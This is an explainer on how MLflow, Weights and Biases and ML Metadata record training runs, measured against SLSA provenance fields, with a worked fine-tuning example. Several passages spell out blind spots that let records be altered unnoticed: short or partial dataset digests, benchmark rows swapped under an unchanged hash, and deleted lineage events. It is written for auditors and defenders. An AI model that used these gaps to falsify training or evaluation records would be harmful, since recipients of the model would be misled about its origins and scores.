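# Experiment trackers and ML metadata stores as records of how a model was trained

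## What these tools record and what provenance requires

An experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights and Biases (W&B), is software that stores the settings, code version, data references and results of machine-learning training. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit a body of data. One execution of that program, whether it finishes or fails, is a run, and everything a tool has stored about it is the run record. A metadata store, such as ML Metadata (MLMD), is a database of the steps in a pipeline and the files that each step read and wrote. An artifact is one of these files or a set of them, such as a dataset or a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training).

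Teams log runs because they rarely train a model only once. An engineer changes the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model, or removes some bad data, and a week later wants to know which of forty attempts gave the good result and how to reproduce it. According to *MLXP* (2024), a paper on replicable experiments in Python, most tools of this kind focus on storing, tracking and versioning files across runs for reproducibility and traceability. TensorFlow's guide to MLMD, *ML Metadata*, compares the stored metadata to ordinary software logging. It lists questions users might ask, including which dataset a model trained on, which settings the team used and when a failed model was released. Engineers ask these questions about their own team's work, usually to find a fault, and have little reason to suspect anyone of falsifying the answers.

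Frontier developers also depend on such tools. OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to buy Neptune, which made an experiment tracker that has since shut down. In the announcement, OpenAI described joint work with Neptune on tools that let researchers "compare thousands of runs". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company planned to integrate Neptune's tools "deep into our training stack".

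### An example run

In a hypothetical example, a team starts with a model that somebody else has trained, which has 7 billion parameters (also called weights). The team fine-tunes the model, meaning that they train it further on their own data, 250,000 rows of text. Training lasts 3,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Partway through, the job crashes, and the team resumes it from the last checkpoint. The code is in a folder under Git, a version-control system that gives every saved state of the code, or commit, its own identifier. Someone has made one edit in the folder and never committed it.

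Strictly speaking, the crash ended one run and the restart began another, so two runs produced the finished weights. Because of the uncommitted edit, the commit identifier in the run record will point to code that differs slightly from the code that ran. Neither fact need cause the team problems, because its members remember both, but a company that receives the model a year later with only the run record can't rely on that memory.

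### Who writes the record

Training code calls an experiment tracker directly. In an example from MLflow's documentation, a script calls `start_run`, then `log_param` with the name "lr" and the value 0.001, and later `log_metric` with a validation loss, a measure of error on data held back from training. The tracker stores what the script passes to it, so if a programmer writes 0.001 in the logging call but sets the learning rate to 0.01, the record will hold 0.001.

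A pipeline, by contrast, can fill a metadata store even if the training script logs nothing. MLMD records each artifact, each execution of a step, and the events that link them, such as a step reading a dataset or writing a model. A user can follow these events backwards from a model to everything upstream of it. In Kubeflow Pipelines, a system for running machine-learning workflows, the backend writes this information itself, according to Kubeflow's *ML Metadata*. A survey of such tools, *Asset Management in Machine Learning* (2021), likewise put experiment metadata databases in a separate category from experiment management tools.

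Those categories are less distinct in practice. TensorFlow's guide also shows a developer's own code registering a dataset by its file path and declaring it the input of a training step. A metadata store filled in this way depends on the developer's honesty and care as much as a tracker does.

### Provenance, digests and signatures

Herschel, Diestelkämper and Ben-Lahmar define provenance as any information that describes how an end product came to be. A model's provenance is an account of the inputs and process that produced its weights. Nobody can recover that account by examining the weights alone. Google (2023) compared examining them to reverse-engineering a program to look for malware, and concluded that inspection cannot settle whether someone has injected bad behavior into a model. Anyone who receives a model therefore has to rely on what other people recorded, and a few cryptographic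 tools help secure those records.

A digest is a short value computed from data. A cryptographic digest of a whole file changes if any byte changes, and for practical purposes no one can construct a second file with the same digest. The common SHA-256 function produces 64 hexadecimal characters for any input, from a one-line settings file to 14 gigabytes of model weights (7 billion weights at two bytes each). A digest computed from a sample of the 250,000 rows would give much weaker assurance, because an edit outside the sample would not change it.

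A signer computes a digital signature over data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly those bytes. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact, made by an identified party, and it normally identifies the artifact by digest. The SLSA specification, a software-industry standard, contrasts attestations with bare signatures on files. A bare signature conveys a single bit of information, and signer and recipient must agree beforehand on what it means, such as "this file is ours" or "this file passed its tests". An attestation states its meaning explicitly, and its signature shows only who made the statement.

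What might such a statement assert about a model? CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project on AI security, sets out three kinds of claim. Applied to the example they look like this:

- **Integrity:** the finished weights have this digest.
- **Provenance:** this fine-tuning process, applied to this base model and these 250,000 rows, produced the weights.
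- **Other properties:** the model reached this score on this benchmark.

Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A", but the claims differ considerably in how much they depend on A. A recipient can check the integrity claim independently by recomputing the digest, and can check the benchmark score by running the benchmark. Checking the provenance claim would require repeating the training, which may not give identical weights even when everyone is honest. Otherwise, the recipient has to believe A or find another witness.

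CoSAI accepts this limit and builds on it with a "claimant model", in which consumers first decide whether they trust the identity behind a claim, then check the signature, then believe the contents. If a claim turns out to be false, they trust that identity less in future. Signatures thus let consumers trace a false claim to its signer, but don't help them detect that it is false. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a similar limit for signed provenance, which may establish how someone built an artifact but should not automatically count as proof that the system is safe or that a person with authority approved it.

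Practice lags behind these requirements. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) observes that developers rarely bind claims about training to the artifacts cryptographically. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's article on signing models with its tools, describes trusted provenance for machine-learning workflows as a future step.

### The fields of a SLSA provenance statement

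SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers how to describe the way a piece of software was made and how far to trust that description. It was designed for ordinary software, where a "build" turns source code into a finished program. In 2023, Google proposed treating training as a build and training data as a dependency, so that the existing rules could apply to models without special extensions. A SLSA statement is therefore a reasonable standard for judging a run record. The main fields in the SLSA provenance format would hold roughly the following for the example run.

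| Field | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Names and digests of the outputs | The finished weight files |
| `buildType` | The kind of process, and so how to read the parameters | Fine-tuning with the team's script |
| `externalParameters` | Inputs set by the platform's user | Code repository, settings file, 3,000 steps |
| `internalParameters` | Values set by the platform itself | Machine type, platform defaults |
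| `resolvedDependencies` | Artifacts fetched before or during the process, ideally with digests | Code commit, 250,000 rows, base model, libraries, the checkpoint used to resume |
| `builder` | The platform that ran the process and vouches for the statement | The training cluster or cloud service |
| `metadata` | An identifier for this execution, with start and finish times | One entry per run, hence two |
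| `byproducts` | Other files worth keeping for debugging | Training logs |

The fields from `buildType` to `resolvedDependencies` make up the build definition, and the last three make up the run details. The format separates a parameter from the thing it refers to, because what a name refers to can change. For example, a user may request the "main" branch of a repository. The request goes under external parameters, and the commit that "main" pointed to at that moment goes under resolved dependencies. Under the same rule, a training record that mentioned "the latest training data" would also have to identify the exact version used.

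SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted, so the recipient must compare them with expected values. The recipient doesn't need to check internal parameters, because it already trusts the platform. The `builder` field represents all the software, hardware and people the recipient must trust for the statement to be honest. When a team trains on its own cluster, those people include the team.

The format requires only the subject, the build type, the external parameters and the builder's identity. Resolved dependencies are optional, and even at Build Level 3, the highest level, their completeness is only "best effort". That gap is tolerable for ordinary software, but it makes the format a poor fit for fine-tuned models, because the dataset and the base model both belong in the dependencies field and are the inputs an outsider most wants to know about. Google acknowledged in the same 2023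 post that describing datasets and pretrained models needed more work.

SLSA also has no dedicated field for loss, accuracy or any other metric. The producer can point to the logs as a byproduct in the statement, or make a separate claim of the kind CoSAI calls "other properties". Tan and colleagues propose a list closer to what trackers collect. It covers data versions and sampling policies, code and configuration, a snapshot of the software environment, hyperparameters (settings such as batch size), random seeds, the type of accelerator chip, and run details such as times, a checksum of the logs and the digests of the outputs.

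### Four questions for a run record

Set against that standard, any run record faces four questions.

1. **Is it complete?** In the example, a record that begins at the restart omits the steps before the crash, and nothing in it need look wrong.
2. **Does it identify the exact code, data and weights?** The commit identifier misses the uncommitted edit. A file path gives the place where the data were, and someone may have replaced them since.
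3. **Were its values true when written?** The logged learning rate may differ from the one in use, by mistake or by design.
4. **Has it changed since?** Anyone with write access to the database may be able to alter a number afterwards.

A good answer to one of these questions does little to answer the others. If a team signs its record a month after training, the signature protects whatever the record contains that day, including a wrong learning rate or any number someone has altered since training. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds a shift from alterable logs towards cryptographically verifiable records. Such work mostly strengthens the answer to the fourth question and, where it uses content digests, the second.

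SLSA grades provenance on completeness, authenticity and accuracy. Completeness is about what information the statement contains, and authenticity is about how firmly a recipient can tie it to the builder. SLSA uses "accuracy" to mean how hard it is to tamper with the statement's generation from inside the build. This is narrower than truth, but it rightly focuses on who could write each value.

### Reported and observed values

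A reported value is one that the training process supplies about itself, such as the learning rate a script passes to MLflow. An observed value comes from a system that the training process does not control, such as the start time a cluster's scheduler records for the job. A single record can contain both. According to Microsoft, Azure Machine Learning automatically tracks code, environment, and input and output data, but model builders must set up the tracking of parameters and metrics themselves.

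The distinction is older than these tools. In 2006, Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues called the two kinds "disclosed" and "observed" provenance in *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection*. They had built a Linux storage system that recorded which files every process read and wrote, along with details such as installed libraries. In one of their examples, a researcher uses biomedical analysis software that keeps its own records, but "fixes" an input file outside the software. The software's records then show the same analysis of the same file giving a different result, with no explanation. A record kept by the operating system would show the change.

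Braun and colleagues found that observation has its own weaknesses. Their system recorded reads and writes but could not identify which of them made up an experiment. Because it could not determine which inputs mattered, it had to record every input that might, so a file's recorded ancestors could include some that never influenced it. It also missed any activity it did not monitor. For the example run, an operating-system log could show that the training process opened the data file, but not that a certain number was a validation loss. Braun and colleagues concluded that the two kinds work best together.

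SLSA draws a comparable line between the tenant, who defines the build steps, and the control plane, the part of the platform the tenant doesn't control. From Build Level 2 upwards, the control plane must produce the provenance. At Level 3 it must also generate or verify every field except the names and digests of the outputs and any optional fields, which the tenant may still supply. The training code could therefore provide a model's list of datasets, which would be a reported value inside a statement signed by the platform.

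An "observed" value may still be under the team's control. The training script may be unable to change the scheduler's log while the team's own administrator can rewrite it, and SLSA's guidance warns that even Level 3 does not cover a malicious insider at the platform. It helps if a record shows where each value came from. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* describes kBs-aibom, a tool that compiles inventories of AI systems and marks each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved, with a pointer to the evidence. In such an inventory, the example's learning rate would be declared, and the contents of the uncommitted edit would be unresolved if nobody had saved a copy.

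## Capturing a training run in MLflow, Weights and Biases and ML Metadata

MLflow, W&B and MLMD divide a training run into different pieces. Each tool collects some of them automatically, and a programmer has to write calls to record the rest. Forgetting a call usually leaves a gap in the record without causing an error.

Suppose the team's script in the example run saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, and the job crashes at step 1,700. The team restarts from the checkpoint at step 1,500, so the program repeats 200 steps and executes 3,200 in all to produce weights trained for 3,000 steps. It leaves six checkpoints of 14 gigabytes each, three from before the crash and three from after.

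The information a tool captures can change between releases. As of late November 2026, MLflow's newest announced release was 3.18.0. W&B's reference pages link to the main branch of its code, not to a numbered release. MLMD's repository has build instructions for Python 3.9 to 3.11 and directs Windows users to version 1.14.0 or earlier.

### MLflow

The script first calls `start_run`, which opens a run with its own ID and start time. (If a script logs something outside any run, MLflow opens one.) MLflow then automatically attaches tags, or short text labels, such as the user's name, the script's name and the Git commit. According to MLflow's documentation for version 3.0.1, it stores the commit if the team runs the code as a Python script or as an MLflow Project, a packaged form of the code, but not if the code runs in a notebook. It stores the branch and the repository's address only for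 Projects. The example team runs `python train.py`, so its record will contain the commit identifier but not the address of the repository. None of the automatic tags covers uncommitted changes, so the record won't show the stray edit.

A script has to log settings and results with explicit calls, unless automatic logging records them. `log_param` stores a name and a value as text. `log_metric` stores a number, and MLflow keeps the whole series, so logging the training loss at every step produces a curve. Each point has a step number and a timestamp, which defaults to the current time unless the script supplies another. Steps can be logged out of order and can be negative.

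This flexibility affects how the crash appears. If the team reopens the same MLflow run after the restart, steps 1,501 to 1,700 will each have two loss values, and a careful reader can spot the restart from the duplicates. If the team opens a new MLflow run instead, each run will hold part of the loss curve, and the two will not be linked unless someone adds a tag or a parent link.

MLflow's *Deep Learning Quickstart* shows how logged settings can differ from the ones used in training. Its script trains a small image classifier and logs six parameters from a single list. Two of them, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data), also control the training. The other four, the batch size, optimizer, model type and hidden layer sizes, are only descriptions, because the script sets the real values elsewhere. If someone changed the batch size from 64 to 128 in the code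 that loads the data but not in the list, the record would still show 64.

Automatic logging reduces that risk. One line, `mlflow.autolog()`, makes MLflow collect settings and results from the training library. For PyTorch, the library in the quickstart, this works only for models trained with PyTorch Lightning, an add-on that supplies the training loop. A team that wrote its own loop has to log everything by hand. With Lightning, MLflow records the losses, the optimizer's name, the learning rate and the finished model. It skips any argument of the training call that the user left at its default, and if a program has several optimizers, it logs the settings of only one. A setting missing from the record may therefore have had a default value, which the reader must look up in the version of Lightning used for the run.

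Datasets also need a call to `log_input` if the training library's automatic logging doesn't cover them. The call attaches a description of the data to the run, but doesn't copy the 250,000 rows themselves. According to MLflow, the description contains a name, a digest and a source such as a file path or web address, and sometimes a list of columns and summary statistics. How MLflow computes the digest depends on the type of dataset. The quickstart downloads a public collection of clothing images and trains on them without calling `log_input`, so the run has no dataset among its inputs.

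MLflow 3 introduced the LoggedModel, a record of a model that is separate from the record of the run. Every call to `log_model` creates one, according to Microsoft's guide to MLflow 3, so a single run can have many. An example notebook from Databricks, which sells a hosted version of MLflow, produces 11 from one run. The example team would create six, one per checkpoint. A metric can link to both a LoggedModel and a dataset. For example, an accuracy score in Databricks' documentation includes a dataset digest, a model ID, a run ID and a step number. A reader can therefore tie a validation loss to the checkpoint at step 2,500, not just to the run.

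In MLflow's published source code, this object's fields include an ID, a name, the location of the files, creation and update times, the ID of the source run, a status, tags, parameters and metrics. None of them is a digest of the weights. The quickstart script saves a checkpoint after the fifth and last epoch, then immediately logs the same weights again as the final model. MLflow gives the two copies different IDs and, without a digest, no field shows that they are identical.

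The source-run field links the finished weights to the run after the restart, but that run may not link to anything earlier. To add that link, the restarted script has to declare the step-1,500 checkpoint as an input. The hosted API that Databricks documents accepts a list of model inputs, identified by model ID. A base model from another company has no such ID until the team creates a LoggedModel for it.

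MLflow doesn't record hardware use by default. According to MLflow's *System Metrics*, the team has to switch recording on and install one extra package for processor and memory figures and another for Nvidia chips. MLflow then takes a sample every ten seconds. The switch doesn't work with Lightning, according to *MLFlowSystemMonitorCallback*, which describes the replacement that Météo-France, the French weather service, wrote for itself. A team that adopts Lightning to get its settings logged automatically may therefore lose its hardware figures.

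MLflow stores all of this in two places. According to MLflow's *Backend Stores*, run and model metadata go into a database, by default an SQLite file called `mlflow.db` in the current folder. Large files such as weights go into an artifact store, which can be a local folder or a cloud storage service. Teams that share records usually run a server backed by a larger database. The default changed recently. Version 3.5.0 still kept metadata as plain files in a folder called `mlruns`, so a team's older records may be there.

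An exported copy of a run can lack the full metric history, because the hosted API's call for fetching a run returns only the latest value of each metric. Someone who exports a run this way gets the final loss but not the loss curve. Fetching the full history requires a separate request for each metric.

### Weights and Biases

In W&B, the script first calls `wandb.init`, usually passing its settings as `config`, a set of names and values that corresponds to MLflow's parameters. W&B then automatically records everything the program prints to the console, along with processor, network and GPU use (GPUs are the chips that do most of the computation in training). The example team's record would therefore include the error message from the crash, if the program printed one.

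W&B can also record the state of the code more fully than MLflow's automatic tags do. It saves the latest Git commit, a list of installed packages, and a file called `diff.patch` that contains any uncommitted changes, which in the example would include the stray edit.

W&B's documentation is inconsistent about whether this happens by default. According to its page on logging, users need to turn on Code Saving in their account settings to get all three. But *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* describes `wandb.init` as collecting the commit and the repository's address automatically, and a W&B help page lists code among the things logged by default. The same help page gives one setting that turns off code tracking and another that keeps the patch on the local machine. A run without a patch may therefore come from a clean folder, or from an account where someone disabled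 the feature.

W&B hides the commit and the launch command from external users, even in public projects. A company given a link to the example team's public project could study the loss curves but could not see which code produced them.

A script logs metrics to a W&B run's history with `run.log`, which can write only to the current or next step. A run that stops at step 1,700 and resumes from a checkpoint at step 1,500 therefore cannot log step 1,501 again. W&B either drops the metrics from the 200 repeated steps, if the script passes its own step numbers, or gives every later point a step number that is 200 too high, if the script leaves the counting to W&B. The resulting curves are tidier than MLflow's, but they hide the overlap that would reveal a restart.

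Automatic capture also preserves mistakes. In one example from W&B, a script logs the loss correctly but prints the model's prediction to the console under the label "loss". The run's console output and its history therefore show two different series with the same name.

W&B records datasets and models as artifacts. A script calls `use_artifact` to declare an artifact as an input to the run and `log_artifact` to store one as an output. According to W&B's *Artifact*, each version has a digest, a number such as v3 and a manifest listing its contents. The manifest cannot change after the script logs the artifact. The team can upload the files or add only a reference to them. With a reference, W&B stores the address and, where possible, a checksum, while the data stay in the team's own storage.

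These declarations form a graph, with arrows from each input to the run and from the run to each output. Starting from the finished weights, a user can look up in W&B which run logged them and what that run used, then do the same for each input. In the example, the finished weights lead to the restarted run, which leads to the dataset and the step-1,500 checkpoint. That checkpoint leads to the run before the crash, which leads to the base model. This path exists only if the script called `use_artifact` for the checkpoint when it restarted. If the script instead opened the checkpoint file directly from disk, it would train the same model, but W&B would not record the link between the checkpoint and the restarted run.

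Programmers may be tempted to name a dataset in free text instead of linking to it. In an example from W&B, the programmer typed "ImageNet-1K" as the dataset and 0.95 as the accuracy into the model's metadata by hand. A reader learns which dataset the programmer believed was used but cannot follow the name to any file.

W&B sends the record to its own cloud by default, though a company can run a private server. A script can also log offline, in which case the record stays on the training machine and the run doesn't appear in the team's project until someone uploads it.

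### ML Metadata

ML Metadata records what a pipeline did, but it has no call for logging a loss at every step. It stores a location and properties for each artifact, settings for each execution, and events that link artifacts to executions. It also stores contexts, which group related artifacts and executions, such as those of one experiment, and can hold shared details such as a commit identifier.

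The example in TensorFlow's guide records a single training job, and every entry needs an explicit call. The developer first defines the types of artifact and execution and their allowed properties. The code then registers the dataset, creates an execution with the state "RUNNING", and submits an event that declares the dataset as the execution's input. After training, it registers the model, submits an output event and changes the state to "COMPLETED". If the process crashed before that change, the state would stay "RUNNING" until someone corrected it.

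The example identifies its dataset by the location `path/to/data` and two properties, day 1 and split "train". The model has the location `path/to/model/file`, version 1 and the name "MNIST-v1". Neither has a digest, and nothing in the example opens the files to check them. A developer could define a property for a digest, but MLMD would store whatever text the developer supplied.

MLMD's strength is the chain of events. For the example run, a complete set would look like this (leaving out the other checkpoints):

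| Execution | Type of event | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Training before the crash | Input | 250,000 rows |
| Training before the crash | Input | Base model |
| Training before the crash | Output | Checkpoint at step 1,500 |
| Training after the restart | Input | 250,000 rows |
| Training after the restart | Input | Checkpoint at step 1,500 |
| Training after the restart | Output | Finished weights |

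An investigator who starts with the finished weights can work backwards as follows.

1. Find the output event for the finished weights. It points to the training after the restart.
2. List that execution's input events. They point to the 250,000 rows and the checkpoint.
3. Find the output event for the checkpoint. It points to the training before the crash.
4. List the input events of that earlier training. They point to the same 250,000 rows and the base model.
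5. Look for output events for the rows and the base model. There are none, so the search ends.

If only the checkpoint's output event is removed, the search ends at step 3, and the base model no longer appears in the ancestry of the finished weights. The remaining entries are all correct, and the checkpoint looks like an ordinary input from outside the pipeline. TensorFlow, whose own example uses the event type `DECLARED_INPUT`, describes events as recording every artifact that an execution used, but this is true only if whoever fills the database submits every event.

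The team can keep the database in an SQLite file or on a MySQL or PostgreSQL server, while the files themselves stay elsewhere. For quick experiments, the team can also use a temporary in-memory database, which is lost when the program ends. MLMD's network server uses a temporary database by default and does not retain entries between calls, so a team has to configure permanent storage to keep any record.

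### Logging from the training code or from the orchestrator

Pipelines seldom rely on each developer to make those calls. An orchestrator, the software that starts jobs on a cluster and passes files between them, can write the entries itself, as Kubeflow's pipeline backend does. According to Kubeflow, the entries in version 26.03 include each task's status and whether its artifacts are available.

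The training code and the orchestrator can record different facts. Only the training code can record the loss at step 1,600 or the learning rate after a scheduled change. The orchestrator can record the command it launched, when the job started and ended, and how many times it retried the job, even if the script crashed too abruptly to log anything. It cannot record a file that the script downloads partway through the run unless someone has set it up to monitor network traffic.

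Databricks combines the two in a service that was still in preview when it published *Track runs with MLflow and the Jobs run page*. Submitting a training job creates a job run, which tracks status, computing resources, retries and console output, and an MLflow run, which tracks the experiment. The platform opens the MLflow run itself, collects hardware metrics for it, and passes its ID to the training code, which adds parameters and losses. After a failure, the platform creates a new MLflow run but keeps the same job run. The crash in the example would therefore produce two MLflow runs linked by one job run, even if the team had logged nothing about the restart.

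This arrangement records restarts well, but it mixes values from the platform and the training code in the same MLflow run. A recipient has to know how the service works to tell them apart.

Values captured automatically can still be reported rather than observed, although a programmer is much less likely to get them wrong by accident. MLflow's automatic logging runs inside the training process, and the training code can turn it off. W&B's console capture copies whatever the script prints. The GPU figures come from Nvidia's own tool, but they reach the record through software that the script started.

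### Many machines, one logger

Training a large model usually involves many processes at once. If the example team uses four machines with eight GPUs each, the launcher starts 32 copies of the script, numbered rank 0 to rank 31. Each copy works on different rows, and after every step the copies combine their results so that they all keep the same weights.

If all 32 copies logged to the same MLflow run, every metric would appear 32 times. Databricks therefore tells users to log from rank 0 only. The W&B integration from the orchestrator company Union.ai also does this by default on a single machine, according to the company's documentation page *Distributed training*. W&B suggests logging from one process for metrics that are available from that process, such as results on a shared validation set or the loss on representative examples.

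The loss logged by rank 0 may not be representative of the whole run. If the processes share the data equally, rank 0 handles about 7,800 of the 250,000 rows in each pass. Unless the script averages the loss across all processes before logging it, the curve describes about 3% of the data. A corrupt file that only rank 20 reads could harm the shared weights and leave little sign of the cause in the rank 0 log.

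Teams can record more by opening a separate W&B run in every process and collecting these runs in a group, which W&B also supports. The example would then have 64 W&B runs, 32 before the crash and 32 after it, for only two runs in the ordinary sense. MLflow lets each machine label its hardware metrics with an identifier so that readers can tell the machines apart. Databricks keeps console logs for each machine, which help after a failure, but plotting a loss curve from them takes extra work. A recipient who finds a single curve should ask which processes it covers.

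### The three records against the SLSA fields

The SLSA fields make a useful checklist for comparing the tools. The table assumes that the example team has made the relevant calls.

| SLSA field | MLflow | W&B | MLMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| `subject` | LoggedModel with an ID and location, no digest | Output artifact with a version and digest | Output artifact with a location; digest only as a custom property |
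| `buildType` | None; the script name or Project entry point comes closest | None; the launch command comes closest | Execution type, such as "Trainer" |
| `externalParameters` | Parameters, stored as text | `config` and launch command | Properties of the execution |
| `internalParameters` | No separate field; Docker image for some runs | No separate field; some machine details | No separate field; whatever the pipeline adds |
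| `resolvedDependencies` | Commit in some cases, declared datasets and models, packages saved with the model | Commit, patch and package list if enabled; declared artifacts | Artifacts with input events |
| `builder` | None; a user name | None; the account that logged the run | None |
| `metadata` | Run ID, start and end times | Run ID, start time and duration | Execution ID, creation and update times |
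| `byproducts` | Any files the script logs | Console output and any files the script logs | Other output artifacts |

Most rows have an entry, but the entries guarantee less than the SLSA names suggest. At Build Level 3, for example, SLSA requires the external parameters to be complete, meaning the user has no other way to influence the build. No tracker guarantees this. The example team could change the training through an environment variable or an edited file without changing the `config`.

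The `builder` row is the emptiest. Under SLSA, consumers should accept only specific pairs of signer and builder, so GitHub, for example, can vouch for its own build service but not for Google's. Trackers have no equivalent rule. In one of MLflow's printed examples, the user tag is "root", the default administrator account on many machines. W&B does better because a script needs an account's key to log anything, but the key identifies only the account and works from a laptop as well as from the training cluster.

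In other respects, trackers hold much more than an attestation would, including loss curves and hardware figures, for which SLSA has no standard field. An investigator could treat a sudden jump in the loss as a possible sign that the data changed, and six hours of idle GPUs as evidence against a claim that they were training throughout. A producer could put these values in extension fields, but SLSA requires consumers to ignore fields they don't recognize, so the values would help only a recipient who had agreed on their meaning.

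Trackers also keep records of failed attempts. A provenance statement describes how a particular output was produced, so an attempt that produced nothing normally leaves no statement. If a team makes forty attempts and picks the model with the best score on a small validation set, that score will tend to overstate how good the model is. A recipient who sees only that model's attestation can't know how many other attempts there were, whereas the tracker lists all forty unless someone deletes them.

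The build attestation, however, records inputs more fully than MLflow's quickstart does. Docker, whose software packages programs together with what they need to run, documents the attestation for an ordinary build. The attestation lists the base image, which is the ready-made package the build starts from, with its SHA-256 digest, and the source repository with the digest of the exact commit. The build tool writes these entries itself. MLflow's quickstart records loss and accuracy every 100 batches and saves the model's weights six times, but never names its dataset as an input.

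Run records are therefore often the fullest account of how training proceeded, but much less often of what went into the model. Part of the difference is deliberate. SLSA advises platforms to keep external parameters few and simple because a consumer has to check each one, whereas an engineer looking for a fault wants every number available. But inputs are missing because trackers usually record a dataset or base model only when the training library or a programmer supplies it. None of the three tools requires a training run to declare a base model. For the example's 7-billion-parameter model, an empty list of inputs could mean that the team trained it from scratch or that someone forgot the line of code that records the base model.

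## Identifying the exact code, data and weights

A run record can list every input without identifying the exact versions used. It may give a commit, a file path and the name of a base model, but a recipient needs to know whether the code, data and weights found there are byte for byte what the run used. Trackers usually record enough to establish this for committed code. For data, how well a tracker identifies the files depends on the library that loaded them, the storage service and the version of the tracker.

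### Uncommitted edits

Git computes a commit's identifier from the contents of every file it tracks and the commit's history. The identifier is normally a 40-character hexadecimal SHA-1 digest. Anyone with the identifier and a copy of the repository can retrieve exactly the code that the team committed.

Suppose the stray edit in the example run makes the script skip every row longer than 2,000 words. The committed code has no such filter, so anyone who repeats the run from the recorded commit will train on all 250,000 rows and get a different model. A digest of the dataset wouldn't explain the difference, because both runs read the same data file.

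An ordinary MLflow run saves nothing about uncommitted changes to the code. According to MLflow's guide to Git versioning, such a run records the branch and the repository's address as well as the commit, which is more than the documentation for version 3.0.1 describes. The guide also covers a newer function, `enable_git_model_versioning`, which is still experimental and needs MLflow 3.4 or later. It records the branch, the commit and whether the folder is "dirty", meaning that it contains uncommitted changes. If it is dirty, MLflow also saves a diff, a line-by-line list of the changes.

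This MLflow function is meant for applications that call language models, not for training. It stores the Git information on a LoggedModel that represents the application's code, and links logs of the application's calls to that LoggedModel. A training script could also use the function, but the team would have to make sure that the LoggedModel and the training run refer to each other. MLflow also reuses an existing LoggedModel when the branch, commit and dirty status all match. If an engineer makes one edit on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, and commits neither, both may end up under the same version.

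W&B saves a `diff.patch` file with each run if code saving is on, so each edit stays with the run that used it. Neptune's tracker did much the same before it shut down. According to Neptune's *Enable or disable Git tracking*, it recorded whether the repository had uncommitted changes, the diff, and the message, author and date of the last commit. If the local and shared branches pointed to different commits, it also saved a second diff against the shared branch, so a colleague could rebuild the code without needing commits that existed only on the engineer's machine.

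Neptune overwrote these diffs whenever a user resumed a run. If the example team had changed its edit after the crash and resumed the same Neptune run, the record would have kept only the version used for the last 1,500 steps. Users could prevent this by uploading the original diff under another name.

| Tool | Sign of uncommitted edits | Contents of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLflow run | None | Not saved |
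| MLflow Git versioning | Dirty status | Diff, on a LoggedModel |
| W&B | A `diff.patch` file | Diff, if code saving is on |
| Neptune (historical) | Dirty status | Diff, overwritten on resuming |

Diffs can also miss new files. Neptune told users who wanted to save a diff by hand to run `git diff HEAD`, which covers only files Git already tracks. If the engineer had written the row filter in a new file, `filters.py`, and never added it to Git, the diff would show at most the line that imports it.

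### MLflow's dataset digests

MLflow's documentation shows the digest `2a1e42c4` for a table of 4,898 white wines. A comment in MLflow's source code recommends that digests be at most ten characters long, ideally eight. Each hexadecimal digit carries 4 bits, so eight digits allow 2³², or 4,294,967,296, different digests.

Finding a second dataset with the same digest as an existing one takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, because each attempt has a 1 in 2³² chance of matching. At a million attempts a second, that is about 72 minutes.

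Accidental matches become likely much sooner, because any two datasets in a collection can match. A collection of *n* datasets contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the probability of at least one match is approximately

1 − e^(−*n*²/2³³).

With 32-bit hashes, the chance that at least two different datasets share a hash reaches one half at about 77,000 datasets. For a team with 1,000 datasets, the chance is about 1 in 8,600, so 32 bits are enough to tell its own datasets apart.

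32-bit digests aren't enough to protect against a dishonest supplier who prepares a harmless dataset and a harmful one together. If the supplier makes 55,000 variants of each, for instance by adding spaces, there is about an even chance that some harmless variant has the same digest as some harmful one. At a million digests a second, this takes about a tenth of a second.

These figures assume that the digest covers all the data, and several of MLflow's do not. Many teams load text datasets with a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. For these datasets, MLflow computes the digest from only the first 10,000 rows. In the example, someone could rewrite the other 240,000 rows without changing the digest. MLflow stores the number of rows and the dataset's size separately, so a large deletion might change those values, but a replacement of the same length would not.

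MLflow passes the whole of a table from pandas, a Python library, to the same helper function that produces the Hugging Face digest. The helper probably stops after 10,000 rows here too, so a recipient should check its code in the MLflow release that logged the run before assuming that a pandas digest covers the whole table.

MLflow uses a different method for Spark, a system that spreads large tables over many machines. It computes the digest from the query plan, the list of operations that produces the table, without hashing any rows. Efficiency is one reason, according to a comment in the code. If someone replaces the data that the plan reads, the digest may stay the same.

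Delta tables, which Spark can read, offer better protection because the format numbers each version of a table and MLflow records the number. But a programmer can pass MLflow a table that is already in memory, with its name but no version. MLflow then looks up and records the latest version number, which will be wrong if someone has updated the table since the program loaded it.

For Polars, another table library, MLflow adds up the hashes of all the rows (a hash is a digest, though not necessarily a cryptographic one). The result depends on every row but not on their order, which can affect which rows the model sees together and therefore its final weights. A comment beside the function describes this as "probably not the best way to hash". According to Polars' *Hash and combine the rows in this DataFrame*, row hashes may differ between Polars releases, so unchanged data can get a new digest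 after an upgrade.

MLflow can also log a dataset without loading it. The digest then covers only the name, source and column list. In one MLflow example, the source is the URL of a compressed file of film reviews hosted at Stanford. If Stanford replaced the file at that URL, the digest would not change.

If the programmer supplies a digest, MLflow stores that text instead of running any of these methods. Databricks' *Log Inputs* likewise describes the digest as an optional string that the client sends. The stored digest is then whatever the client reported, which could be stronger than the default or a value left in the script from last month.

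### Evaluation data

MLflow computes a separate hash for evaluation data, the data used to test a model. Version 3.3.1 used MD5, an older hash function, to compute it from the number of rows, the column names, and the first five and last five rows. In a table of 250,000 rows, the other 249,990 could change without changing the hash. A description in the code mentions the first and last 20 rows, but the actual setting is 5.

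A team could replace the hard questions in the middle of a 1,000-question benchmark with easy ones without changing the hash, so anyone relying on the score couldn't use the hash to detect the change.

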